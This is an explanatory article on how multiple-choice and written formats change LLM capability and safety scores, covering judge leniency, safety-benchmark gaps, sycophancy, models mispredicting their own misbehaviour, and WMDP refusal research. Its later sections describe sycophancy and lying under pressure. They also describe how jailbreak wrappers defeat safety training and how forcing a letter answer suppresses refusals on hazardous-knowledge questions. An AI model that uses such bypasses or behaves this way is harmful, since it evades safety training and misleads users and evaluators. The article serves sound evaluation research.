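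"Latent" also has an older statistical meaning, which refers to underlying factors inferred from patterns in data. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyses the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and finds that three such factors, which it identifies as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explain much of the variation. These factors summarise scores that models have already achieved, so they are not evidence of abilities that testing has missed.

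### Three imaginary models

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. Three models take it:

- The eliminator can tell that all three distractors are wrong, but has no idea of the answer until it sees the list.
- The ranker gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 on every question, behind two unlisted wrong answers, like the model in the earlier argon example.
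- The B-picker writes the right answer every time, but replies "B" to every multiple-choice question.

The table adds a model that knows nothing and guesses.

| Model | Choosing among options | One written answer, greedy decoding | At least one right answer in ten written samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminator | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ranker | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| B-picker | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesser | 25% | 0% | 0% |

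A model that only eliminates wrong options and a model that ranks the right answer above the others get the same score in both of the usual formats, although only the second could ever write the answers. In multiple choice, a model that always picks B scores no better than one that guesses. Real models are less extreme, but Wang and colleagues found signs that models do sometimes choose the least wrong option, and bias toward particular option letters is well documented.

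The single written answer is the right measure of unaided performance. The ranker should fail on this measure, because a user who asks once gets a wrong answer. But a single answer is a misleading measure of stored knowledge, because the ranker has learned something about every answer. Ten samples reveal that knowledge, and they also show what a persistent user could get, provided the user can recognise the right answer among the ten.

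Multiple choice is the right measure when the real task comes with a list of candidate answers. The eliminator and the ranker would be equally useful to a doctor who wants a model to choose among four possible diagnoses. But the result depends on which answers are listed. If every question included a wrong answer that the ranker places above the correct one, its score would fall from 100% to zero.

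### Is a multiple-choice score an upper bound?

It is tempting to combine the two formats by treating the written score *G* as a lower bound on capability *C*, and the selection score *S* as an upper bound:

$$G \le C \le S$$

The argument for the lower bound is that a model which writes a right answer must be able to write it. The argument for the upper bound has more steps:

1. A model that could produce the right answer, under any elicitation, would recognise it in a list.
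2. Having recognised it, the model would prefer it to every distractor.
3. The test would record the option that the model prefers.

The lower bound is the sounder of the two, but it depends on the judge. Chandak and colleagues had strong models judge written answers without a reference answer, and more than 80% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. If a model answers 50% of questions correctly and the judge accepts a fifth of the wrong answers, the reported score is 60%, so it is no longer a lower bound. Giving the judge a reference answer makes this less likely, but Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the judge by giving a vague reply or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that a model that does well only when another model judges it would look suspicious.

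The weakest step in treating a multiple-choice score as an upper bound on a model's ability is assuming that the model can record its choice. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the base version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, scored 25% when Lee and colleagues asked it for a letter, the same as guessing. It scored 81% with likelihood scoring. After ten worked examples, it scored 82% with letters, so its first score was not an upper bound even on its later performance in the same format. Further training had a similar effect, as the instruction-tuned version scored 86% with letters and no examples.

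The problem is worst in models that have had little training. *OLMES* (2024) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through its first round of training and tested it on MMLU, a multi-subject exam. The model's lettered answers were random until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, but likelihood scoring showed some knowledge before then. Later, the lettered format became more informative. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin, in *Fine-Tune on the Format*, report that small models and models without instruction tuning often fail to produce the right letter. They propose training such models on the format before testing them.

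A model may recognise the right answer but still prefer an attractive distractor, such as the dramatic summary in *LongAudioSpan*. It might also need a long calculation to find an answer that it cannot recognise at a glance. If a test lets the model reason when writing but not when choosing, it can score higher when writing.

A safer upper bound might be the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one format. Liu and colleagues measured this for GLM4-9B, an open model, with 11,842 questions that they rewrote as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Each question had three wordings per format, and the model counted as solving a question in a format if it got at least two of the three right. On the held-out questions, it solved 48% in multiple choice, 77% in at least one format and 12% in all four.

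Most of that 77% could be luck. A model that guessed each answer at random would get at least two of three true-or-false questions right half the time, and at least two of three four-option questions right about 16% of the time. Even if it failed every written question, it would solve 1 − (0.5 × 0.84), or 58%, of the problems in at least one format. Some of the source questions have ten options, which lowers this figure slightly. The 77% is therefore probably a valid upper bound, but too loose to be very useful.

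In well-trained chat models, selection scores are usually higher than written scores, but the exceptions are too large to treat the selection score as an upper bound on the written score. A high selection score may come from elimination or from clues in the options. A low selection score is good evidence that the model lacks the ability only if the model handles the format well and the wrong options are not unusually attractive.

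### How well each score matches written answers

The most direct comparison of formats comes from Chandak and colleagues, who asked how well each scoring method agreed, question by question, with whether the model's written answer was right. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

Here *P*ₒ is the share of questions on which the two methods agree, and *m* is the average share of questions that they mark as right. As before, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

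On the hardest level of MATH, the set of competition problems, a rule-based program can check whether a written answer equals the correct one, so its verdict served as the truth. For the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Verifying each option separately | 0.43 |
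| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood scoring without listed options | 0.07 |

Having the reference answer mattered far more than the grader's size. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the reference, barely more than the tiny model.

The 0.26 for multiple choice is low partly because scores differ between the formats. If a model writes right answers to 50% of questions and chooses correctly on 80%, including every question it can answer in writing, the two results agree on 70% of questions. But *P*ₑ is 0.545, so π is only 0.34. In the experiment, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right only in multiple choice. With a written score of about 52%, this implies that roughly 29% of all questions were right only in multiple choice and 5% only in writing. The model therefore chose wrongly on about a tenth of the questions it answered correctly in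 writing, which is further evidence against treating the multiple-choice score as an upper bound. Single runs exaggerate such figures, however.

The 0.43 for verification reflects the disagreement described earlier, which the nearly equal averages hid. The very low figure for likelihood scoring is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the method does not let the model work through a competition problem.

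Answers to GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, are in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues graded models' answers by hand. Two of the researchers each compared about 800 answers per test, from four models, with the reference answers. The analysis used the questions that were clear enough, 126 from GPQA-Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. On these, recent models that were given the reference answer and asked whether a response matched it agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Grades from models judging without a reference matched the human grades less closely, and results from multiple choice and verification matched them least.

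Removing the options also changed how the models ranked. On the clear GPQA-Diamond questions, the best of 17 models scored about 60% on written answers, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply in the rankings. On MMLU-Pro, the models that fell included Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Small commercial chat models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. A plausible reason is that their developers train them for conversation, while developers of open models often advertise multiple-choice scores. Changing the model that did the matching did not significantly change the rankings.

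However, rankings do not always change with the format. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, six chatbots ranked in the same order whether or not they were given options. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested are now old, so their results are better evidence that rankings can depend on the format than of which current models would change rank.

### What the comparison leaves open

This comparison measured how well each method agreed with a human's or checking program's grades of the model's written answers. Answer matching had a large built-in advantage because it grades those same answers, whereas multiple choice grades a different response to a different prompt. Even with Llama 2 7B Chat, a weak model from 2023, as the matcher, answer matching agreed with the human graders at least as well as multiple choice did.

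If the researchers had instead treated the chosen option as the truth, multiple choice would have scored a perfect 1, and flawless grading of the written answers would have scored only 0.26. The study shows that a multiple-choice result poorly predicts whether a model will write the right answer to the same question, but not that written answers are closer to latent capability. Answer matching would correctly mark the ranker in the thought experiment wrong on every question.

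The comparison still suited Chandak and colleagues' aim, which was to measure how well models generate answers. A fairer version would have the model answer each question in writing a second time and measure how well the two sets of written results agree. A repeat of the same test should predict the first result at least as well as any other format could. If the two written runs agreed at 0.8, the 0.26 for multiple choice would be a serious failure, but if they agreed at only 0.4, much of the disagreement would be ordinary variation between runs.

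One MMLU-Pro question shows how hard it can be to judge a model's ability from either format. The task is to find the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen gas double in volume at constant temperature in a reversible process. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without options, Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K, which is correct for the gas alone. None of the ten options is close to that number, so a model given them might correct its misreading of "total" and work out the right answer, showing an ability that the test without options missed. But zero is also the only option without a unit, and a model could pick it for that reason alone.

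Determining which score better reflects latent capability requires a measure independent of both formats. One way is to take questions that a model gets right only in multiple choice, let it reason at length, sample many answers, and count how often the right one appears. Doing the same with questions that it fails in both formats would show how much of that success comes from the extra reasoning and sampling alone. *The Benchmark Illusion* took a small step in this direction with its sampling test on pruned models.

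### Repairing multiple choice

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue for keeping multiple choice but using it less and writing better questions. They advise deciding which ability to test before choosing a format. If the ability is a real task such as coding, the test should use that task. Multiple choice suits reading comprehension, checking objective facts, and tasks in which a model has to compare answers. It is a poor match for most user requests. They estimate that at most 7.2% of requests in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations involved evaluating or comparing answers, while multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

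Many of the proposed fixes for multiple-choice tests come from school testing. One is negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers and lets the model abstain. With four options and a deduction of a third of a point, a blind guess earns an average of 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0 points. A model that can rule out two options gains a third of a point on average by guessing between the other two. Other scoring rules have the model rate its confidence in each option or strike out wrong options until it is unsure.

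Item response theory, another borrowed tool, estimates the skill of each model and the properties of each question together. In a common version, the probability that a model with skill θ answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If weak models do better on a question than strong ones, *a* is negative, and the answer key may well be wrong. A plain success rate would miss this, because a question that only the best model solves and a question that only the worst model solves look equally hard.

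These repairs would catch guesses and faulty questions, but they would not distinguish the imaginary eliminator from the ranker. Negative marking lowers the B-picker's score from 25% to zero but leaves the other two at 100%, because they always choose correctly. Balepur and colleagues therefore also recommend two formats that require writing. One is a short answer without options, and the other requires the model to choose an option and justify it, which could expose a model that had only eliminated the alternatives. Graders would need to be careful with these justifications, because a model that has seen the right answer can often write a convincing one, and models' explanations do not always reflect how they chose.

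Raman and colleagues tested two popular fixes for multiple-choice tests. The first replaced one option per question with "none of the above", which was correct a quarter of the time on four-option questions. When models saw only the options and not the question, this cut the advantage of reasoning models over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. But the reasoning models then chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, in part because they often treated the question as a possible trick. The second fix used more and harder distractors. Reasoning models still got more clues from the ten options of MMLU-Pro than other models got from the four options of MMLU. Raman and colleagues recommend reporting a model's reasoning and its final selection separately. In the later version of their study, they add that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its actual mistake, so errors on multiple-choice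 tests are also hard to interpret.

### Choosing a format for each question

Another approach is to choose the format separately for each question. Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether a model should answer each question by letter or by likelihood scoring. They trained it on examples labelled with the format in which the model had answered correctly or with more confidence. Compared with using the better single format throughout, the classifier raised average scores by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, but lowered them by 1.2 points on MMLU. When people instead labelled the examples by how the questions were worded, scores fell on nearly all the tests, by 17 points in one case. Lee and colleagues conclude that a fixed format often understates what models can do.

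A simpler explanation for the largest gains is that the classifier's input includes the position of the right answer. Suppose a model always replies "A" in the lettered format. A classifier that knows the right position can send every question whose answer is A to the lettered format, where the model gets it right without any knowledge, and send the rest to likelihood scoring. The expected score is then 25% plus three quarters of the likelihood score with four options, or 50% plus half the likelihood score with two. The last column below applies this calculation to two base models whose lettered scores were close to chance.

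| Test and model | Letters | Likelihood | With classifier | Expected from the position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 3.2 1B | 25.1% | 62.7% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 78.5% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| PIQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 49.1% | 76.7% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| PIQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 81.2% | 91.0% | 90.6% |

The match is very close, but it does not prove that the classifier worked this way, and the explanation fits less well for models that handle letters properly. Even so, these gains can't count as evidence of latent capability until someone repeats the experiment without giving the classifier the answer. The finding that models do better with letters on some tests and with likelihood on others does not depend on the classifier, so it still stands.

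### What a gap measured if training closes it

If a little training closes a format gap, the gap may have come more from unfamiliarity with the format than from missing knowledge. Mistral Small's 25% on HellaSwag is a clear case. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model how everyday events continue, so they must have taught it how to answer with letters.

Liu and colleagues provide a larger test. They trained GLM4-9B for one pass on questions in all four formats, and compared it with a version trained only on multiple choice. Both were then tested on new questions:

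| Training | Multiple choice | Open questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 21.1 points |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 26.6 points |
| All four formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 18.4 points |

Training only on multiple choice widened the gap because it raised the multiple-choice score without improving the model's answers to open questions. A developer who trained this way could report progress that users would never notice. Training on all four formats raised both scores but narrowed the gap by less than three points. It used about twice as many examples as the multiple-choice version, although a mixed version of equal size still reached about 31% on open questions.

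Training could not have removed the whole gap, because some of it comes from lucky guesses. If every question had four options and the model kept the same guess across wordings, correcting for guessing would reduce the gap to about four points before the mixed training and three points after it. This is the largest the correction could be, because some questions had more options and the model's guesses may have varied. Even so, the modest effect of training on the gap is weak evidence that the remaining gap reflects a deep difference between choosing an answer and writing one.

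The rise in written scores is harder to interpret because the model may have learned to express what it already knew, or it may have learned facts and methods from training questions on similar subjects. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, the same training raised open-answer scores only from 23.4% to 24.6%. A general skill at writing answers should have produced a larger gain, although these tasks depend less on stored facts.

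*How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on writing step-by-step instructions, helps check whether a model has merely learned the expected form of an answer. The researchers gave the same further training to copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in its first round of training. Only the copies that were already well trained improved a lot. This suggests that the benefit did not come only from learning the form, since the early copies should then have gained about as much as the later ones.

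That result counts against format learning as the whole explanation. The later copies may have had more knowledge for the training to bring out, or they may have been better at learning new things. A tester could separate these two explanations by training a model to write answers about one subject and then testing it on facts from an unrelated one. If the model began to write answers about the second subject that it could previously only choose, the training can't have supplied those facts, and the earlier written score must have understated what the model knew.

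## Judging what is safe and answering safely

On capability tests, models usually score higher when they choose an answer than when they write one. On safety tests they often score lower when choosing, and the same model that writes a harmless reply picks a harmful one from a list. The difference depends largely on what counts as passing. A question about who wrote a book has one right answer, and a model that declines to reply fails. A request to insult a generation has many acceptable replies, including a refusal, a change of subject or even a blank reply. A written safety test can therefore be passed in more ways than a written capability test. Multiple choice removes this advantage, because the model has to pick the one safe option and a refusal to pick usually counts as a failure.

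### Fake Alignment

In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) argued that the reversal exposes a weakness in safety training. They tested 14 chat models, all now old, on questions about fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue. Judging by the scores, there were 75 questions, 15 per topic. They asked each one both as an open question and as a choice between a safe and an unsafe reply. The safe replies came from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the published examples of them are all refusals. The researchers generated the unsafe replies with prompts that get around a model's safety training, then checked and edited both replies by hand so that they clearly differed. GPT-4 judged whether the answers to the open questions were harmful.

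The 14 models averaged 94.7% for safety in their written answers, with scores from 85% to 100%. In multiple choice, they averaged 50.9%, with scores from 10.7% for MOSS-SFT to 96% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

To check whether the models were just bad at multiple choice, Wang and colleagues also gave them 100 school science questions from ARC in both formats. Average scores were 76.2% in multiple choice and 81.5% when the models wrote their own answers. Because the difference was small, the researchers concluded that the models could handle multiple choice and that the problem was specific to safety.

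Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to mismatched generalisation, an idea from earlier work on why safety training fails. A model's first round of training gives it a wide range of abilities, but safety training covers only some of the situations in which it can use them. A model trained mostly on written refusals may learn the style of a safe reply without learning what makes a reply safe. It would then write good refusals but fail to recognise one in a list. They call this fake alignment, where alignment means agreement with human values.

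They tested the idea by training two of the weakest models, ChatGLM2 and MOSS-SFT, to write the safe replies to the test's own questions. Both then wrote safe replies every time, but ChatGLM2's multiple-choice score rose only from 17.3% to 29.3%, and MOSS-SFT's fell from 10.7% to 6.7%. The models had practised the safe reply word for word and still usually did not choose it. This fits the idea, but it would also happen if the models were picking letters without regard to content, because practice at writing safe replies would not change that.

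### How the pass rule widened the gap

A model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose the safe reply in every order of the options. A model that always answers "A" therefore scores zero, although it picks the safe reply half the time. A model that guesses randomly each time passes 25% of two-option questions. MOSS-SFT scored well below that, at 10.7%, so it probably either kept choosing the same letter or preferred the unsafe replies, but we can't tell which from the total score.

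The rule's effect has a limit. If *s* is the share of questions a model passes in both orders, and *m* is its average accuracy over the two orders, then

$$s \le m \le \frac{1+s}{2}$$

because a question that the model passes in both orders adds one full mark to the average, and any other question adds at most half a mark. Applied to the average of 50.9%, this means that ordinary scoring could have given anything up to 75.4%. The gap in favour of written answers would then be about 19 points instead of 44. Letter preference could explain more than half of the published gap, but not all of it.

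The ARC control is inconclusive because Wang and colleagues describe the every-order rule only for the safety questions. If they scored ARC in a single order, a preference for certain letters would have lowered the models' scores much less there. The average ARC scores also obscure differences between models. Vicuna-7B scored 61% in multiple choice and 85% in writing, so it did have trouble with the multiple-choice format.

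In the published results, the 14 models rank in almost the same order by multiple-choice score on ARC as by multiple-choice score on safety, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. Their written ARC scores correlate less closely with the multiple-choice safety scores, at about 0.70. Fourteen models are a small sample, and several belong to the same families, but much of what separated the "fake aligned" models from the others seems to have been skill at multiple choice.

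GPT-3.5 Turbo's 96% may also be inflated, because the researchers name it as a source of the safe replies and models tend to prefer their own text. In *STONIC* (2026), a study of how to measure models' values, every eligible model preferred the answer it had generated.

Wang and colleagues later trained five models on multiple-choice versions of more than 900 questions from another safety dataset. The share of questions that the models answered safely in both formats rose to roughly 80% or more, and ChatGLM2 gained 69 points. The researchers see this as better alignment. But they built the training options the same way as the test options, so a model could have improved just by learning to pick the reply that starts with an apology.

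### SG-Bench

Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, found the same reversal with more questions. They tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests. When the models replied in writing to the plain requests, none failed more than 2.7% of the time. When they had to choose between a harmless and a harmful reply, failure rates ranged from 4.3% for Claude 3 Haiku to 66.1% for Llama 3 8B. In a verification task, where the models judged single replies as safe or unsafe, failure rates ranged from 7.7% to 50.1%.

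Some of these failures were refusals to answer rather than choices of the harmful reply. Llama 2 13B failed 31.6% of the multiple-choice questions, but this includes refusals, which made up 13.9% of all questions. For the other four models that Mou and colleagues checked, refusals made up less than 4%. Llama 3 8B, which was not among those four, failed more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Three worked examples cut its failure rate to 23.4%, so much of its trouble was with the format or the instructions. But similar examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate from 6.5% to 24.7%.

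At least three models have scores on both tests, and not all of them scored higher on the same one. ChatGLM3-6B chose safely on 45% of the questions in *Fake Alignment* and about 91% of those in *SG-Bench*. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on *SG-Bench*, with about 79% against 96%, and so did Qwen-7B, with 47% against 55%. The tests used different questions and instructions, and *SG-Bench* told models to put harmlessness first. A multiple-choice safety score can evidently depend heavily on how the tester sets up the choice.

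### Matched questions on newer models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the formats on newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered 220 matched items, drawn from five tests, in both formats. In each format, it answered every item once directly and once through a program that asked it three times and combined the answers, for a total of 4,400 answers across all models. The two procedures gave nearly the same totals, so the table pools them.

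| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Written | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (not just agreeing with the user's opinions) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | Written, by 19.6 points |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | Written, by 4.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | Written, by 5.7 |
| Facts about AI systems | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | Multiple choice, by 1.0 |
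| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | Multiple choice, by 9.2 |

The most useful comparison is MMLU, where all five models scored 7 to 11 points higher in multiple choice, so they did not have a general problem with choosing among options. Part of that advantage came from questions that made little sense without their options. Excluding three questions whose wording referred to the options reduced the advantage from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the direct condition. The ten questions about AI systems are too few to support a conclusion, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points in one direction to 15 in the other.

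The averages hide large differences between models, especially on sycophancy:

| Model | Multiple choice | Written | Written higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 32.9 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 16.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 2.9 |

Of the five models, the one that looks least sycophantic is GPT-5.2 in multiple choice but Claude Opus 4.6 in written answers, so a buyer who saw only one set of results could pick a different model from one who saw the other. On BBQ, the models scored between 90.0% and 96.7% in multiple choice, but all scored at least 97.5% in written answers, so the written scores barely distinguish them.

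A program read the chosen letters, while another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the written answers. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the whole measuring procedure and does not claim that the models are safer in one format. The change in the BBQ figure supports this caution. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a multiple-choice score of 83.0% and a gap of 16.2 points. The written score is the same in the revised paper, so the whole change came from the multiple-choice score, even though that format is supposed to be easier to grade.

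### Why written answers look safer

Differences in grading could account for the smaller gaps. On BBQ, the gap is 29 answers, out of 600 in each format. In another part of the study, taking the last valid letter in a reply as the answer, instead of the first, raised Llama 4's BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%, far more than the format gap. Grades for written replies can vary just as much. When Mou and colleagues had four models grade replies to prompts designed to defeat safety training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate ranged from 14.9% to 38.7%, depending on the grader.

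The judge did not raise the written scores on MMLU, as it should have if it was lenient about everything. But each test had its own grading instructions, so the judge could still have been lenient only on safety. A model audited 30 of the written BBQ answers and found none that the judge had wrongly passed. That audit was small and covered the test with the smallest safety gap, so it is weak evidence that the judge graded sycophancy correctly. No person has regraded the written answers without knowing the judge's verdicts.

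Multiple choice may also be a harder test of safety because it shows the model the unsafe answer. In a sycophancy question, the user describes themselves and their views, and one option agrees with them. A model answering without options has to produce that agreement itself, and it can also give a balanced reply that doesn't take a side. Gringras suggests the visible option as a possible cause but did not test it.

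In a small trial with BBQ, written answers lost their advantage over multiple choice when models were told to name a person. Some BBQ passages do not contain enough information to answer the question, and the unbiased response is to say so. Gringras told two models to name a person in their written answers to ten questions each. The judge passed 12 of the 20 replies, compared with all 20 when the models could write freely and 15 in multiple choice. This is weak evidence because Gringras chose the questions using earlier multiple-choice results, and the instruction steered the models away from an answer that multiple choice still allowed.

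However, caution cannot explain the whole BBQ gap. Most of it came from the 28 items whose passages contain the answer, where models scored 91.1% in multiple choice and 99.3% in writing. A wrong choice on those items is a safety problem in the usual sense only if it is biased. The model may instead have chosen the option that the passage doesn't give the answer.

It remains plausible that safety training is shallow, especially in the older models, and *SG-Bench* offers better evidence for this than the multiple-choice scores do. Mistral 7B failed on 2.7% of the plain written requests but on 47.1% of the same requests when *SG-Bench* wrapped them in text meant to defeat its safety training. Both versions asked for written answers, so the difference cannot come from a preference for certain answer letters or from seeing an unsafe option. The model's safe behaviour depended on how the request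 looked. A low multiple-choice score does not necessarily reveal the same weakness.

For the newer models, the visible option and the freedom to hedge seem the more likely causes of the sycophancy gap, though the judge's standards could produce the same pattern. If the judge counts a balanced reply as independent, models that hedge more will improve more when they write answers instead of choosing them. To separate these explanations, a tester could offer a model each of its own safe written replies beside the unsafe option, in both orders. A model that consistently picked the unsafe option would have a real problem judging safety. If it picked its own reply, the original gap probably came from the wording of the options or from the grading. Since models favour their own text, the tester should repeat the trial with safe replies from another model.

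### Stated values and actual conduct

Tests of a model's values raise a similar problem. Nair and Wang point out in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* that these tests often rely on short surveys, whereas people mostly use models for long, open-ended replies. A model might choose the right value from a list and then act against it.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models predict their own behaviour. They used nine tests, including ones for sycophancy, bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Each test measured how often a model misbehaved in different situations. For example, one measured how often it dropped a correct answer when a user objected, broken down by subject. They then asked the model to estimate these rates. Across 12 versions of nine models, the average correlation between the estimated and measured rates was only 0.04.

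Asking the model which of two situations would bring out the behaviour more raised the correlation somewhat, to 0.22. This may have worked better because the model did not have to report any particular rate of bad behaviour. When models estimated their rates directly, the estimates were on average 19 points below the measured rates. But the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour far better than either method, with a correlation of 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models' predictions describe how AI assistants generally behave, with a favourable bias, and contain little information specific to the model itself.

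Models' choices among values are not always consistent either. In *STONIC*, the strength of a model's endorsement of individual values predicted its choices between conflicting values in only 10 of 35 model configurations. The order of the options also changed the choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models picked the option matching a named value 88.7% of the time, and did worse when told to answer as a person who held that value. The drop was small, averaging 3.9% for Gemini, the model that fell most. Both tasks had the model choose from the same four options, so the comparison is weak evidence of how models act in open-ended tasks.

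*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) matches the choice and writing tasks more closely. For each scenario, a model first marks ten values as ones to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally, and then writes advice to the user. A scorer still has to decide which values the advice expresses, and in *STONIC* such labels changed with the scorer. Games avoid this difficulty because the moves need no interpretation. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can explain how two players should take turns in a coordination game but fail to take turns when they play.

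Some stated preferences do carry over into action. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models acting as agents the task of sending a small sum in bitcoin to various recipients, and counted how many times they tried. It also had each model rate how much it liked the idea of each donation, from 0 to 100. Liking and effort correlated at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, these figures are imprecise, but they are well above the 0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar found for direct estimates. Unlike those estimates, rating a donation does not require a model to forecast its own behaviour or admit to anything bad, so a tester may learn more about conduct by asking what a model likes than by asking how often it would misbehave.

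## Refusal and removed knowledge under different formats

Because refusals usually count as wrong answers, safety training can lower a model's written score without changing what it knows. If the same model still picks a letter when told to, its selection score stays where it was and the format gap widens. Suppose a model chooses correctly on a share *s* of the questions, refuses a share *r* of them in writing, and writes right answers to a share *g* of the rest. Then

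$$\text{gap} = s - (1-r)g = (s-g) + rg$$

With *s* = 0.6, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4, the gap is 30 points, and refusals cause 20 of them. The refusal-corrected score, *g*, is the model's accuracy on the questions it did not refuse. It is a fair estimate of how often the model could have written the correct answer only if the refused questions were no harder than the others.

### Refusing in writing but picking a letter

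*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used public test of hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They left out sensitive material and asked about closely related subjects, so the test is a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The public version has 3,668 questions.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave these questions to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with Qwen's reasoning switched off. For the written version, they removed the options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them. They sampled ten replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. In the letter version, they counted a refusal when the most probable first token was not A, B, C or D.

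Llama refused in about 10% of its written replies and Qwen in 1.3%. Both models almost never refused in the letter format, even on questions that Llama usually refused in writing. They chose correctly about as often on questions they had refused in writing as on the others. For example, Qwen was right on 40 of the 67 questions it had refused at least once. By the formula above, refusals could add at most 10 points to Llama's format gap on the whole test and about one point to Qwen's. The effect is large only on the questions that trigger refusals.

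Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that letter scores on WMDP mainly measure knowledge and do not test the refusal training. Their results support this. They also argue that when the models answer by letter, they use knowledge they decline to state in writing. This is less certain, because the study counted refusals in the written replies but did not grade the answers. The models could have made some of the right choices by elimination or from clues in the options.

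### Evidence from inside the models

The researchers also compared the formats using the tuned lens, a tool that estimates which token a model would output if it stopped processing the prompt at a given layer. In the letter format, the probability of the right letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 of Llama's 32 layers, and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump looked the same whether or not the model refused the question in writing. In the written format, the probability of the token that usually opens a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11, and rose further on questions that the model often refused. These results show when the two kinds of reply take shape, but not whether one prevents the other.

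Epifantsev and colleagues also measured how closely a model's activations on each WMDP question aligned with its refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. A score of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. For questions that Llama usually refused, alignment was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the written format and 0.035 to 0.038 in the letter format, roughly three times lower. Harmless questions scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones 0.34, so even in the written format, the refused WMDP questions resembled harmless questions more than harmful ones by this measure. Qwen showed the same tendency, but too weakly to confirm.

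To test for a causal link, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. On questions that Llama usually refused in writing, this lowered the probability of the right letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of the refusal token from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen, the letter choice was harder to disrupt and refusal did not return, so the causal result holds only for Llama.

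Even in Llama, most of the refusal did not come back. Some increase was also expected because probabilities sum to one, so lowering the probability of the letters raises that of other tokens. The random heads do not control for this, since switching them off barely lowered the letters' probability. The refusal token gained about a third as much probability as the right letter lost, which suggests that the lost probability did not simply spread evenly across other tokens. Comparing the refusal token's gain with that of a harmless opening word, such as "The", would be a better test.

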